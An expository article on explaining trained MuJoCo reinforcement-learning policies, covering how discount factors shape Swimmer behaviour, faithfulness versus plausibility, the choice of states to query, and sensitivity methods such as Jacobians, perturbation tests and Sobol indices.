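# Post-hoc explanation of continuous-control reinforcement-learning agents: what explanations of MuJoCo policies can and cannot establish

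## The tasks, the policies and what a post-hoc explanation is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. When the task is to move a robot, the result is usually a neural network, whose tens of thousands of numbers together turn sensor readings into motor commands. A person cannot read any of these numbers as a reason for a command. Post-hoc explanation is the attempt to find out, after training and without altering the network, what the commands depend on. In continuous control, each command is a real number, such as a torque, rather than a choice from a short list. Much of the research on continuous control uses a handful of simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Swimmer and HalfCheetah are two of the simplest.

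The vocabulary is small. At each time step the agent receives a state, a list of numbers that describe the body, and issues an action. The simulator then computes the next state and a reward, which is a single number. Each number in the state is a feature. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy, written π. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes deterministic policies, which give one action for each state, from stochastic policies, which give a probability distribution over actions. The return is the total reward over an episode. Most training algorithms maximise a discounted version of it,

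G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the weight of rewards that arrive later. This looks like a technicality. On Swimmer it decides what the body learns to do.

### Two simulated bodies

Swimmer is a chain of three rigid links lying in a shallow two-dimensional pool. Two motors turn the joints between the links, and the chain moves only by pushing against the fluid's drag. HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged running animal, seen from the side, with a motor at each thigh, shin and foot. Both are standard tasks in the open-source library Gymnasium, whose *Swimmer* and *Half Cheetah* pages specify them in full.

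| | Swimmer | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Position features | angle of the front link; angles of the two joints | height and tilt of the body; angles of back thigh, shin and foot and of front thigh, shin and foot |
| Velocity features | sideways and forward velocity of the front tip; angular velocities of the front link and the two joints | forward and vertical velocity; angular velocities of the body and the six joints |
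| Number of features | 8 | 17 |
| Action | 2 torques, each from −1 to 1 | 6 torques, each from −1 to 1 |
| Time per action | 0.04 s | 0.05 s |
| Reward per step | forward velocity − 0.0001 × sum of squared torques | forward velocity − 0.1 × sum of squared torques |

An episode lasts 1,000 steps in both tasks, and falling over does not end it early. By default the state leaves out how far the body has travelled, which encourages the policy to behave the same way wherever the body is. Full torque on every joint reduces the reward by 0.6 per step in HalfCheetah but by only 0.0002 in Swimmer, so the two rewards differ more than they seem to. Returns are easy to convert to speeds. Gymnasium's reward threshold of 360 for Swimmer corresponds to an average of about 0.36 metres per second, and a HalfCheetah policy with a return near 10,000 runs at 10 metres per second or slightly more.

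### One control step

Take HalfCheetah with a common network design, two hidden layers of 256 units, which *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) sets out. The simulator supplies the 17 features as a vector s. The network multiplies s by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each of the 256 results and replaces every negative result with zero (the "ReLU" operation). It does the same again with a second matrix. Finally it forms six weighted sums of the second layer's outputs and passes each through the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1:

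h₁ = ReLU(W₁s + b₁)
h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂)
a = tanh(W₃h₂ + b₃)

The six numbers in a are the torques. The simulator applies them for five physics steps of 0.01 seconds each, then returns a new s. The network has no memory and no plan beyond what these three lines compute. The lines contain 71,942 adjustable parameters (68,610 for Swimmer).

Not every policy has this shape. Stable Baselines3's *Policy Networks* page, the documentation of a widely used training library, lists default layers of 64 and 64 units for the algorithm PPO, 256 and 256 for SAC, and 400 and 300 for TD3. It also notes that PPO clips its actions at the limits, whereas SAC and TD3 squash them with tanh. This difference matters a good deal for explanations. If a PPO network outputs 1.7 for a joint whose limit is 1, the joint receives 1, so a feature that raises the output from 1.7 to 1.9 has no effect on the body's motion.

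### Which policy is under explanation

Many of the policies that people try to explain were trained with one of three algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), runs the current policy, makes actions that did better than expected more likely, and clips the training objective so that large changes in any action's probability bring no further gain. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains a stochastic policy to maximise both return and entropy, that is, "to succeed at the task while acting as randomly ..." (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*). Twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3), introduced in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), trains a deterministic policy using two critics, networks that estimate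 the return to expect from an action in a given state. It uses the lower of the two estimates because earlier methods of this kind tended to overestimate the return (*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

A TD3 policy is a single function from state to torques, so it is clear what to explain. A PPO or SAC policy outputs a normal distribution over actions, from which the agent samples during training. The network computes the mean of that distribution from the state. SAC's network also computes the spread from the state, whereas PPO's spread is usually a separate set of learned numbers that doesn't depend on the state. Researchers normally use the mean action for evaluation, so the mean policy is the natural one to explain, although it differs slightly from the policy that training optimised. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), the original SAC paper, reports that using the mean action generally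 earns a higher return than sampling does, but that the mean is not in general the action that would maximise return. An explanation of the mean also leaves out the spread, which in SAC changes with the state.

The name of the algorithm does not determine how the trained network behaves. The TD3 paper lists HalfCheetah returns after a million training steps of about 9,637 for TD3, 2,347 for SAC and 1,795 for PPO. For DDPG, which TD3 is based on, it lists 3,306 for one implementation and 8,577 for the paper's own. SAC's developers trained it for ten million steps and reached roughly 11,500. "A SAC policy for HalfCheetah" could therefore be a slow runner or a very fast one, and there is no reason to expect the two to use their sensors in the same way.

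Swimmer is the clearest warning that the discount factor can change which behaviour an agent learns. For years standard methods scored around 100 or less on it, often sticking near 40, while cruder search methods passed 300. *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer* (Franceschetti, Lacoux and colleagues, 2022) traced the gap to the discount factor, γ, by comparing the speed of three typical behaviours over an episode. Two begin with a violent throw of the tail, which gives a higher peak speed than swimming, and then slow down; in one of them the body folds into a U and stops. The third is a steady, snake-like undulation. With the usual γ of 0.99, a reward at the thousandth step counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, of a reward at the start, so the lunge earns a higher discounted return than swimming. With γ = 0.9999, the last step still carries about nine tenths of the weight of the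 first, and the undulation earns the higher return.

When Franceschetti and colleagues trained with γ = 0.9999, four standard algorithms (SAC, TD3, TRPO and TQC) all passed 300, though two of them were somewhat unstable. They did not test PPO, TRPO's successor. They also mention a quite different fix, which is to move the point where the simulator measures speed from the chain's front joint to the head. By their account, a throw of the tail jerks the front joint forward, and measuring at the head removes most of the benefit of this trick.

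Training had found very nearly what the discounted objective rewards, so the low-scoring policies were not failures of optimisation. If an analyst downloads one of these policies and asks which features it relies on, the answer may be correct, but it will describe how the network holds a stalled body in a U, because those states fill nearly all of the episode. That answer would make no sense as an account of how to swim. An explanation of a Swimmer policy is therefore hard to interpret without the policy's undiscounted return and discount factor.

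### How simple can a good policy be?

These tasks hardly need a neural network, which came as a surprise in 2018. In *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht trained policies in which each torque is a weighted sum of the features. Their method runs one episode with all the weights nudged in a random direction and another with the opposite nudge, then shifts the weights towards whichever did better. The best runs returned 365 on Swimmer, with 16 weights, and 6,722 on HalfCheetah, with 102 weights.

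*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018), the preprint of the same work, compares its linear policies with published results. The linear policies scored 361 on Swimmer, against about 110 for PPO, but 5,024 on HalfCheetah, against about 11,500 for SAC after ten million steps. So a linear policy can make HalfCheetah run, at roughly half the speed of the best networks of the day. In light of the later finding about discounting, the higher Swimmer score mostly reflects a different training objective rather than an advantage of linear policies. Random search scores whole episodes with no discount factor, while the networks it beat were trained with one.

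A linear policy that works shows that a good policy can in principle have a simple explanation, at least for Swimmer, but it is not direct evidence about how a given network behaves. Many different functions can produce the same return, and the one that training produces has little to do with simplicity. Mania and colleagues saw this variety even among linear policies. On Humanoid, a more complicated body, different random seeds gave policies that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. To learn whether a particular network behaves like a linear rule, researchers study that network's own actions by fitting simpler models, such as trees, to it. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also suggests that the benchmarks have more to do with "taking advantage of simulation approximations in MuJoCo" than with sensible walking. If that is right, a true explanation of a fast HalfCheetah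 may be partly an explanation of the simulator's quirks.

### What counts as an explanation

A linear policy with 16 visible weights has built-in, or "intrinsic", interpretability because the weights describe the policy completely. A post-hoc explanation is produced separately, after training, for a policy that nobody can read directly. Saulières reviews more than 250 papers and finds no agreed way of classifying the field, but the division between intrinsic and post-hoc recurs, as does the one between local and global explanations. A local explanation concerns one action in one state, such as why the back thigh received a torque of 0.8 at step 412, while a global explanation concerns the whole policy.

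Built-in interpretability comes in degrees. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, point out that "interpretability" has no clear definition. They instead use "simulatability", roughly how easily a person could work out the policy's action from the state by following its computation, and note that a small network may be more simulatable than a very deep decision tree. Simulatability does not cover the movement that the actions produce. Someone who can compute both of Swimmer's torques by hand from 16 weights still cannot tell by looking at the weights that the body will undulate.

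The most important distinction in judging post-hoc explanations is between faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it correctly predicts what the policy does, including what it would do if someone changed its inputs, and plausible to the extent that a human reader finds it convincing. An explanation can have either quality without the other. The two are easy to confuse in locomotion tasks because everybody has intuitions about running. For example, "The policy watches its height in order to time the landing" sounds right even if the network's output barely depends on height.

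In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) analysed a TD3 policy for HalfCheetah with two layers of 256 units and a return of about 9,668. They divided its running into phases and fitted a simpler, readable model to the policy's actions in each. In the phase where the front leg strikes the ground, the readable model accounts for 61 per cent of the variation in the torques and gives weight to the front thigh and to control of the front foot. They take this sensible picture as support for the view that the model has captured the policy's main focus, despite the unexplained 39 per cent. They may well be right, but a picture that makes sense to a reader is evidence of plausibility, and the unexplained part falls at the impact, where one would most like to know what the network is doing. Only a test on the policy could show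 whether the model has captured its main focus.

### Why these tasks are convenient, and why they are hard

MuJoCo tasks are well suited to studying explanation methods. HalfCheetah's policy receives 17 numbers with names and physical units, so a claim such as "the front foot's torque depends on the body's tilt" is specific enough to be proved wrong. By contrast, a policy that plays a video game from the screen receives thousands of pixels, none of which means anything alone. Experimenters can also restart the simulated body from a chosen posture as often as they like.

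Continuous actions are harder to explain than discrete ones. In a game with four moves, one can ask why the agent went left and not right, but a torque of 0.43 has no such obvious alternative. The agent also sets six torques at once, so there are 102 pairs of feature and torque to account for in every state.

The features are also interdependent. Nearly every angle appears in the state together with its rate of change, and in a regular gait the joints move in a fixed rhythm, so much of one leg's position can be predicted from the other's. If two features always rise and fall together, we cannot tell from a recording of the policy in action which of them the network uses. An experimenter can change one and hold the other fixed, but that may create a combination of posture and motion that the running body never reaches, where training never shaped the network's response.

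Each action changes the body's next state, which changes the next action, twenty or twenty-five times a second. A feature with a tiny influence on any one torque might keep the gait stable over a hundred steps, while the next correction might cancel the effect of a feature with a large momentary influence. Yasui and colleagues argue for this reason that input–output relationships at a single time step are not enough to explain locomotion. The loop can even make sensing partly unnecessary, since some controllers drive such bodies with a fixed rhythm and no sensors. Evidence about what a network depends on therefore does not settle what the task requires, or vice versa.

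## Choosing the question and the states to explain

The question "Why did the back thigh push just then?" can be about how the network computed the torque, what the push did for the run, or what an observer could have forecast from the body's posture, and the answers can conflict. The analyst also has to choose which states to ask about, and for a body with a regular gait that choice can change the answer completely.

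### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish three targets of explanation. Behaviour is the agent's choice of action in a given state. Outcomes are the consequences of acting, which they measure by expected return. Predictions are estimates of those consequences by the agent or an outside observer.

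Their example is a self-driving car that navigates by road signs, each showing an arrow and a distance. The sign at the first junction points right and reads 10 miles, and the car turns right. The sign at the second points left and reads 2 miles, and the car turns left and arrives. The reward is −1 for each turn and 10 for arrival, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would have been just as good, because that route is equally long. A wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map and ends the episode.

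Suppose the car follows the arrow when the arrow is visible and otherwise turns at random. Beechey and colleagues measure a feature's contribution by hiding it, both alone and together with the other feature, and averaging the changes. This gives the following credits.

| | Arrow, first junction | Distance, first junction | Arrow, second junction | Distance, second junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
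| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Outcome (expected return) | 0 | 0 | +5 | 0 |
| Prediction (estimated return) | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, the arrow determines the turn but makes no difference to the return. At the second, hiding the arrow leaves an even chance of scoring 9 or −1, an average of 4, so seeing it raises the expected return by 5 points. The distance never affects the car, but it helps forecast the return. Without any information, the best estimate is 8.5, the average over the two junctions, and a sign that reads 10 miles lowers it to 8. The arrow also gets some of the credit for that forecast because the car sees a right arrow only when it is far from its destination.

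This scheme needs adjusting for a simulated robot because the probability of any exact torque is zero. Beechey and colleagues therefore define behaviour in continuous tasks as the policy's mean action. They give no continuous example, because that would require estimating how often the policy visits each part of a continuous state space. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) greatly reduced the computation needed, but again for discrete actions. They name the same estimate as a key challenge for continuous states.

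The definition of outcomes transfers less well. It hides a feature only while the agent is in one particular state, which makes sense for a state such as a road junction. HalfCheetah almost never returns to exactly the same 17 observation values, so hiding the feature would alter one action in a thousand-step episode, usually with little effect on the return. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group, also includes a version that hides the feature in every state. That version is closer to what people mean when they ask whether a running policy needs a sensor.

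### Why the critic does not explain the actor

PPO, SAC and TD3 all train a critic alongside the policy network, or actor. The critic's estimate of return is a single number, which is easier to explain than six torques. Beechey and colleagues list several studies that applied SHAP, a software package for computing Shapley values, to a value function. Such a study explains the critic's predictions, so its results should not be read as an account of the agent's behaviour.

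Beechey and colleagues show the mistake on a two-by-two grid where the best action is always to go north, so the agent needs neither coordinate. The return is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the top. Yet when they explained the critic in a bottom square, the row coordinate received −0.5, because learning the row lowers the estimate from 8.5 to 8. The opposite error occurs in noughts and crosses, where a perfect player always draws against a perfect opponent. The critic therefore outputs zero for every position, and no square receives any credit, even when two of the opponent's marks force the player to block.

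A small formula shows how the same thing can happen with torques. Let the critic's estimate for torque a in state s be

Q(s, a) = f(s₂) − (a − s₁)²

The best torque is a = s₁ for any function f. If f is large, an attribution of the critic will give nearly all the credit to s₂, which has no influence on the action. In HalfCheetah, forward velocity is a plausible s₂. A body that is already moving fast will probably collect more reward over the next few steps, so a good critic will predict a higher value for it whether or not the actor's torques depend on speed.

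The critic helps shape the actor during training, because TD3 shifts the actor's weights in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. That update depends on how the estimate changes with the action, and f(s₂) drops out of the calculation. After training, deleting the critic would not change how the body runs.

### Five claims about a feature

Even after a researcher chooses to explain either behaviour or outcomes, a sentence such as "the policy uses the front foot's angle" can mean several things. Five of these meanings, ranging from weakest to strongest, need quite different evidence.

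| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Nudging the feature here changes the action | Small changes to the feature in one state, with the other features held fixed |
| The policy depends on the feature across visited states | Changes of realistic size, in states sampled from many rollouts |
| The policy's return depends on the feature | Full episodes in which the policy receives a wrong or missing value |
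| No policy can do the task well without the feature | New policies, trained without it |
| The network represents the feature and uses it in a stated way | Measurements of the hidden units, and changes to those units that alter the action as predicted |

The ordering reflects how much one has to show, but it is not a strict chain of implication. For example, a network can represent and use a feature that the task does not need.

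Nudging a feature in one state gives only weak evidence about how much the policy as a whole depends on it, whether or not the action changes. If a torque equals tanh(3s₁), its slope is 3 where s₁ is 0 and less than 0.0001 where s₁ is 2, so someone who tested only the second state would conclude that the feature was irrelevant. Even dependence across many states is weak evidence that a feature affects return. The arrow at the first junction completely controls the car's behaviour but has no effect on return.

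Researchers overclaim most easily when they infer what a task requires from one policy's return. If HalfCheetah collapses when an experimenter cuts off a sensor, its policy relied on that sensor, but another policy might have learned to run without it. Training a single good policy without the sensor refutes the claim that the task requires it, whereas repeated failures only make the claim more likely, because training can fail for unrelated reasons. For example, researchers traced years of poor Swimmer scores, which had looked like evidence that the task was hard, to the discount factor.

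Claims about what a network represents need evidence from inside the network. Yasui and colleagues conclude from their HalfCheetah study that the policy "internally acquires a quasi-periodic phase structure". They identified the phases by clustering recorded states, which shows convincingly that the running body repeats a series of postures, but not that anything in the network represents a phase. The linear policies that Mania and colleagues trained also make HalfCheetah run, presumably in a repeating cycle, and they have no hidden units that could represent that cycle.

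Beechey and colleagues warn that the Shapley values their method computes do not reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a screen that influence a game-playing agent, and found that the explanations drawn from them were often unfalsifiable. They recommended using the maps to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by changing the game. The same advice applies to a bar chart of attributions for HalfCheetah's 17 features.

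### Which states to ask about

All of these claims depend on which states are chosen. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee et al., 2018) divides states into those an agent meets when it follows its own policy, those it could reach only by acting differently, and valid states that no policy could reach from the usual start. The practical options for a simulated robot are similar.

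**Visited states** are recorded from rollouts. They are the right sample for describing what the policy normally does, and they weight each situation by how often it occurs. However, a thousand-step episode contains a short start from rest and a long steady gait, so a random sample includes very few states that show how the policy starts moving or recovers from a stumble.

**States after a push** are still physically possible, but they lie outside the agent's usual trajectories. Witty and colleagues produced such states by making the agent take a few random actions before handing back control, or by starting it midway through another agent's run. In MuJoCo, an experimenter can also add velocity to a joint.

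**Artificial combinations** come from changing one number in the observation and leaving the rest alone. Most attribution methods do this, often implicitly. In HalfCheetah, the features are heights, angles and velocities that the simulator can set separately, so many of these combinations are possible postures that the gait never produces. Others are impossible, such as a torso so low that, at the given leg angles, a foot would be below the floor.

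Even a small departure from the states an agent usually visits can harm its performance. Witty and colleagues trained an agent on Amidar, a game in which the player earns points by tracing the lines of a grid, and then started it with one line already filled in. Its score fell by roughly a factor of ten, although the change had brought it closer to finishing the level. The agent was an older type that worked from pixels, so the result does not show that MuJoCo policies are equally brittle, but it is a reason not to assume that a network will respond sensibly just outside the states it usually visits.

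### How a steady gait hides the answer

Some questions cannot be answered from visited states alone. In *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026) applied a refined version of their clustering method to TD3 policies for three bodies. Over ten random seeds, HalfCheetah's running split into about eight phases on average. Each phase lasted roughly one control step and almost always led to the same next phase. If a stride passes through most of these phases, it takes about 0.4 seconds, and the point in the stride nearly determines all 17 features.

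Two joints that swing in a regular rhythm show how one feature can stand in for another. Let the first joint's angle be θ₁ = sin(ωt), so that its angular velocity is v₁ = ω cos(ωt), and let the second joint follow with a lag δ. Then

θ₂ = sin(ωt − δ) = cos(δ) · θ₁ − (sin(δ)/ω) · v₁

If two joints move as sine waves of the same frequency, the second joint's angle, θ₂, is an exact weighted sum of the first joint's angle and velocity. A policy that reads θ₂ and a policy that ignores the second joint can therefore issue identical torques as long as this motion continues. This redundancy is general, although real gaits are not pure sine waves, and HalfCheetah's impacts with the ground make it a worse fit than Swimmer's smooth undulation.

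In *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025) proved that the states reached within a short time lie close to a surface whose dimension is at most one more than twice the number of motors. The proof applies to very wide networks with one hidden layer, under some further assumptions. The bound is 5 for Swimmer, which has 8 features, and 13 for HalfCheetah, which has 17. Their estimates of the dimension from recorded runs in four MuJoCo tasks were below the bound and far below the number of features. They pooled runs from several seeds, so the steady gait of a single policy is probably simpler still.

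The extreme case is the clearest. Suppose two features are equal, s₁ = s₂, in every state that the body visits, and consider three policies:

a = s₁
a = s₂
a = (s₁ + s₂)/2

If the body starts in a state where the features are equal, all three policies issue the same torque, so the simulator computes the same next state, where the features are equal again, and so on to the end of the episode. The rollouts are identical for these three policies and for every policy of the form a = w·s₁ + (1 − w)·s₂, for any w. No amount of data recorded from them is enough to determine which policy produced it. A model fitted to the recordings will still assign credit to the features, but the split will depend on the fitting method. A regression that penalises large weights will split the credit evenly, while a decision tree may use s₁ throughout.

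Querying the network with s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0 distinguishes the three policies, which output 1, 0 and 0.5. In practice two features are rarely exactly equal, so recordings contain a little evidence. But if s₁ and s₂ never differ by more than 0.01, the torques of the three policies also never differ by more than 0.01.

This problem has more serious consequences in imitation learning, where a program is trained to copy an expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) reports that giving an imitator more information could make it perform worse, because it relied on features that accompanied the expert's actions without causing them. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical symptom, in which the imitator has low error on recorded data but performs poorly when it controls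 the system itself.

### What it costs to leave the gait

On states the agent does not visit, the network's output may be an accident of training. Take a linear policy a = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂, trained only on states where s₁ = s₂. Every gradient update changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them keeps its random initial value throughout training. A query might correctly show that one network has weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but another seed could give 0.3 and 0.7 and produce exactly the same running. The finding would be true of the network but would not help explain the running. *Explore-Go* (2024) makes a related point about generalisation, that a policy trained to be optimal on only a narrow set of states is likely to overfit correlations that hold there.

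Training usually covers more states than the final gait does, which makes the problem less severe. HalfCheetah's episodes continue after a fall, and early versions of a policy move erratically. TD3 and SAC keep these experiences in a replay buffer, a store of past states and actions that they learn from repeatedly. An analyst who has the buffer can check whether an artificial query resembles anything the network trained on. The buffer is a poorer guide to what the finished policy normally does. Beechey and Şimşek fitted explanations to buffer data from a code-breaking game. Reweighting the data towards the final policy reduced the error, but it was still higher than when they used states the policy itself had visited.

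Researchers disagree about whether to make such queries at all. Beechey and colleagues prefer to fill in a hidden feature only with values that occur alongside the known ones, because they consider a policy's response to an undefined state uninterpretable. In their road-sign example, this rule gives the arrow and the distance 0.25 each for the turn, even if the car does not use the distance, because either feature is enough to identify the turn at the two junctions. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) explains that this approach can credit features that have no effect on the model, while the alternative queries the model outside its data.

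*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither approach is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the two questions as how the output would change if somebody forced a feature to another value and how the expected output changes once somebody observes the feature. Forcing is the relevant test of whether a particular network depends on a particular sensor, because observation alone cannot distinguish a = s₁ from a = s₂. Observing is the better guide to which sensors would let an engineer predict the torques.

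A simulator can avoid much of this dilemma. Pfrommer and colleagues separated real from spurious inputs by choosing the system's starting state, which breaks correlations without creating impossible states. The same approach can work for explanation. If an experimenter restarts the body mid-stride with s₁ raised by 0.2 and everything else unchanged, the three policies above change their first torque by 0.2, 0 and 0.1. The first torque is the clearest evidence because the disturbance spreads to other features within a few steps. The method fails only where physics ties two features together, as with two sensors on the same joint. The analyst then has to edit the observation directly, and the result will matter to the body's motion only if one of the sensors malfunctions.

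## Sensitivity analysis: changing inputs and watching the action

Anyone with a copy of a policy network can run it as often as they like, so the most direct way to find out what it depends on is to change its inputs and record how the torques change. Infinitesimal changes give derivatives, while changes as large as the variation in a real stride give perturbation tests. Sobol indices, a standard tool for studying computer models in engineering, are calculated by varying all the features at once and working out how much of the variation in the action is due to each. All of these methods study the network apart from the body, one action at a time. Research on adversarial noise, in which the body keeps moving while the policy acts on falsified observations, helps to show how much such measurements reveal about a whole episode.

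### The Jacobian

The Jacobian of a HalfCheetah policy is a table of derivatives with 6 rows, one for each torque, and 17 columns, one for each feature. The entry

Jᵢⱼ = ∂aᵢ/∂sⱼ

is the rate at which torque i changes as feature j increases while the other 16 features stay fixed. For a network with two hidden layers and a tanh output, the chain rule gives the whole table at once:

J = diag(1 − a²) · W₃ · D₂ · W₂ · D₁ · W₁

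W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the network's weight matrices. D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each hidden unit that is active in the current state and a 0 for each unit that outputs zero. The factor 1 − a² is the slope of the tanh function. Deep-learning libraries compute the derivatives automatically, with one backward pass through the network for each of the six torques, so a thousand-step episode takes seconds.

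The raw entries are not comparable across features, because their size depends on the units. Suppose that a torque follows the rule

a = 1.0·θ + 0.1·v

where θ is a joint's angle in radians and v is its angular velocity in radians per second. The angle's derivative is ten times the velocity's. If someone records the angle in degrees, its derivative drops to 0.017 and the velocity comes out ahead, although nothing about the policy has changed.

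The usual remedy is to multiply each derivative by the feature's standard deviation over the visited states. If the joint angle follows a sine wave with a period of 0.4 seconds, the standard deviation of the velocity is about 16 (2π/0.4) times that of the angle. Standard deviations of 0.3 radians for the angle and 4.7 radians per second for the velocity give scaled sensitivities of 0.30 and 0.47. The velocity now ranks first, whichever units the recording uses.

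The last step is to average over visited states:

Mᵢⱼ = σⱼ × average of |Jᵢⱼ|

where σⱼ is the standard deviation of feature j. Without the absolute value, a feature that raises a torque in one half of the stride and lowers it in the other could average out to nothing. Adding up a column of M gives one score per feature, but this treats a unit of action at the thigh as equivalent to a unit at the foot.

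Scaling by σⱼ can mislead in two ways. First, many implementations normalise the observations before they reach the network, so derivatives with respect to the network's inputs already include a scale, and multiplying by σⱼ would count it twice. The second problem is specific to control. A policy that regulates a quantity well keeps its standard deviation small. Suppose a policy corrects the body's height using a torque with a slope of 10 per metre, and this keeps the standard deviation of the height to 0.005 metres. The scaled sensitivity is then 0.05, near the bottom of any ranking. After a push that lowers the body by 0.05 metres, the same correction uses half of the available torque. The low score is accurate for the steady gait, but it doesn't show that the policy could do without the feature.

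### Torques at their limits

Scaling does not solve the saturation problem seen earlier with tanh(3s₁). For a = tanh(5s) at s = 1, the torque is 0.9999 and the derivative is 5 × (1 − tanh²5), or about 0.0009. The derivative is close to zero even though s alone determines the torque, which is −0.9999 at s = −1.

Averaging over visited states helps only if some of them fall on the slope between the two extremes. HalfCheetah's stride may last only about eight control steps, so a feature could jump from near −1 to near 1 in a single step. If a recording contains only the two extremes, the average derivative is still 0.0009.

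This is a realistic worry. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) examined policies for the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of MuJoCo tasks. The policies could output any torque within the limits, but their outputs were often at or near the extremes, particularly for a walker, a four-legged robot and a finger that spins an object. The researchers then trained policies restricted to full torque in one direction or the other, which is called bang-bang control. With four quite different training algorithms, these policies generally did about as well as the ordinary ones. Bang-bang policies could also imitate trained ordinary policies well on every task tried except Humanoid, which suggests that the intermediate torques had contributed little.

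Optimal control theory explains why. Let b be the benefit of one extra unit of torque at a given instant, including its effect on future reward. Without a torque penalty, the best torque a maximises b·a, so it is 1 when b is positive and −1 when b is negative. A penalty of c·a² changes the best torque to b/(2c), or to the nearest limit if that value is out of range. As Seyde and colleagues note, a quadratic penalty therefore does not generally lead to bang-bang control. But with Gymnasium's small penalties, the best torque is still at its limit whenever the size of b exceeds 0.2 for HalfCheetah or 0.0002 for Swimmer. A well-optimised Swimmer policy should therefore saturate nearly all the time, and a HalfCheetah policy often, since a fast one receives a reward of about 10 per step. A trained network need not be optimal, so an analyst should count the saturated steps before trusting any average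 of derivatives.

One response is to differentiate the network's output before the tanh. In the example, that derivative is 5 everywhere. It is the right derivative for studying when a torque switches direction. If s is rising at 10 units a second, adding 0.1 to it makes the switch happen 0.01 seconds earlier. But away from the switch, it exaggerates the feature's influence, because moving the output from 5 to 6 leaves the torque almost unchanged. PPO's clipped torques call for the same care, because their derivative is exactly zero.

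### Changes of realistic size

A perturbation test measures a difference in the network's output instead of a derivative. The analyst takes a visited state s, changes feature j to obtain s′, runs the network on both and records the change in each torque, π(s′) − π(s). The feature's score is the average size of this change over many states, and it depends heavily on which value replaces the original.

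Adding noise keeps the state close to the original, so this method has the same weakness as the derivative. At s = 1 in the tanh example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the torque by less than 0.001 on average. Replacing the feature with its mean is more revealing. If s spends half its time at 1 and half at −1, its mean is 0 and the torque always changes by 1. But the policy never visits s = 0 and never outputs the resulting torque of 0.

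Taking the replacement value from another, randomly chosen time step avoids that problem. In half of the trials s keeps its value, and in the other half the torque reverses, a change of 2. Each replacement is a value the feature really takes, although it may not fit the other 16 features. If the analyst draws replacements only from the same point in other strides, the combinations are far more natural. However, the test then measures the response to small differences between strides, and in a regular gait these may be close to zero. A perturbation test is therefore hard to interpret unless the report states where the replacement values came from.

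Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, applied both approaches to a PPO policy that sets the output of industrial air compressors. They held the tank pressure at five values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar and swept the forecast demand from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity. The policy's response was smooth with one compressor but had abrupt jumps with three. They interpret the jumps as the policy bringing in another machine.

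Bezold and colleagues also averaged absolute derivatives over 800 randomly generated states. Pressure ranked first in every configuration, and a ranking by Shapley values mostly agreed. In one configuration, with three compressors and a three-step forecast, the derivatives ranked the first forecast value above the current level of every compressor, while the Shapley values ranked one compressor's level above that forecast. Jumps like those in the sweeps may be one reason for this disagreement, because few sampled states fall on a jump and the derivative is small on either side. Bezold and colleagues treat the general agreement between the methods as robust evidence about what governs the policy. It is some evidence, but both methods used randomly generated states, so it cannot show that the ranking holds for the states the running system visits.

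### Sobol indices and interactions

Changing one feature at a time can also miss effects that depend on combinations. Sobol indices deal with these by treating the features as random variables and dividing the variance of the output among them. Panin (2019), in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels*, gives the standard definitions. For one torque a, the first-order index of feature j is

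Sⱼ = Var( E[a | sⱼ] ) / Var(a)

To compute it, fix sⱼ, average the torque over all the other features, and measure how much that average varies as sⱼ changes. The total index is

Tⱼ = E[ Var(a | all features except sⱼ) ] / Var(a)

To compute the total index, one fixes every feature except sⱼ, measures how much the torque still varies, and averages the result. This index includes every interaction involving sⱼ. HalfCheetah has 102 indices of each kind.

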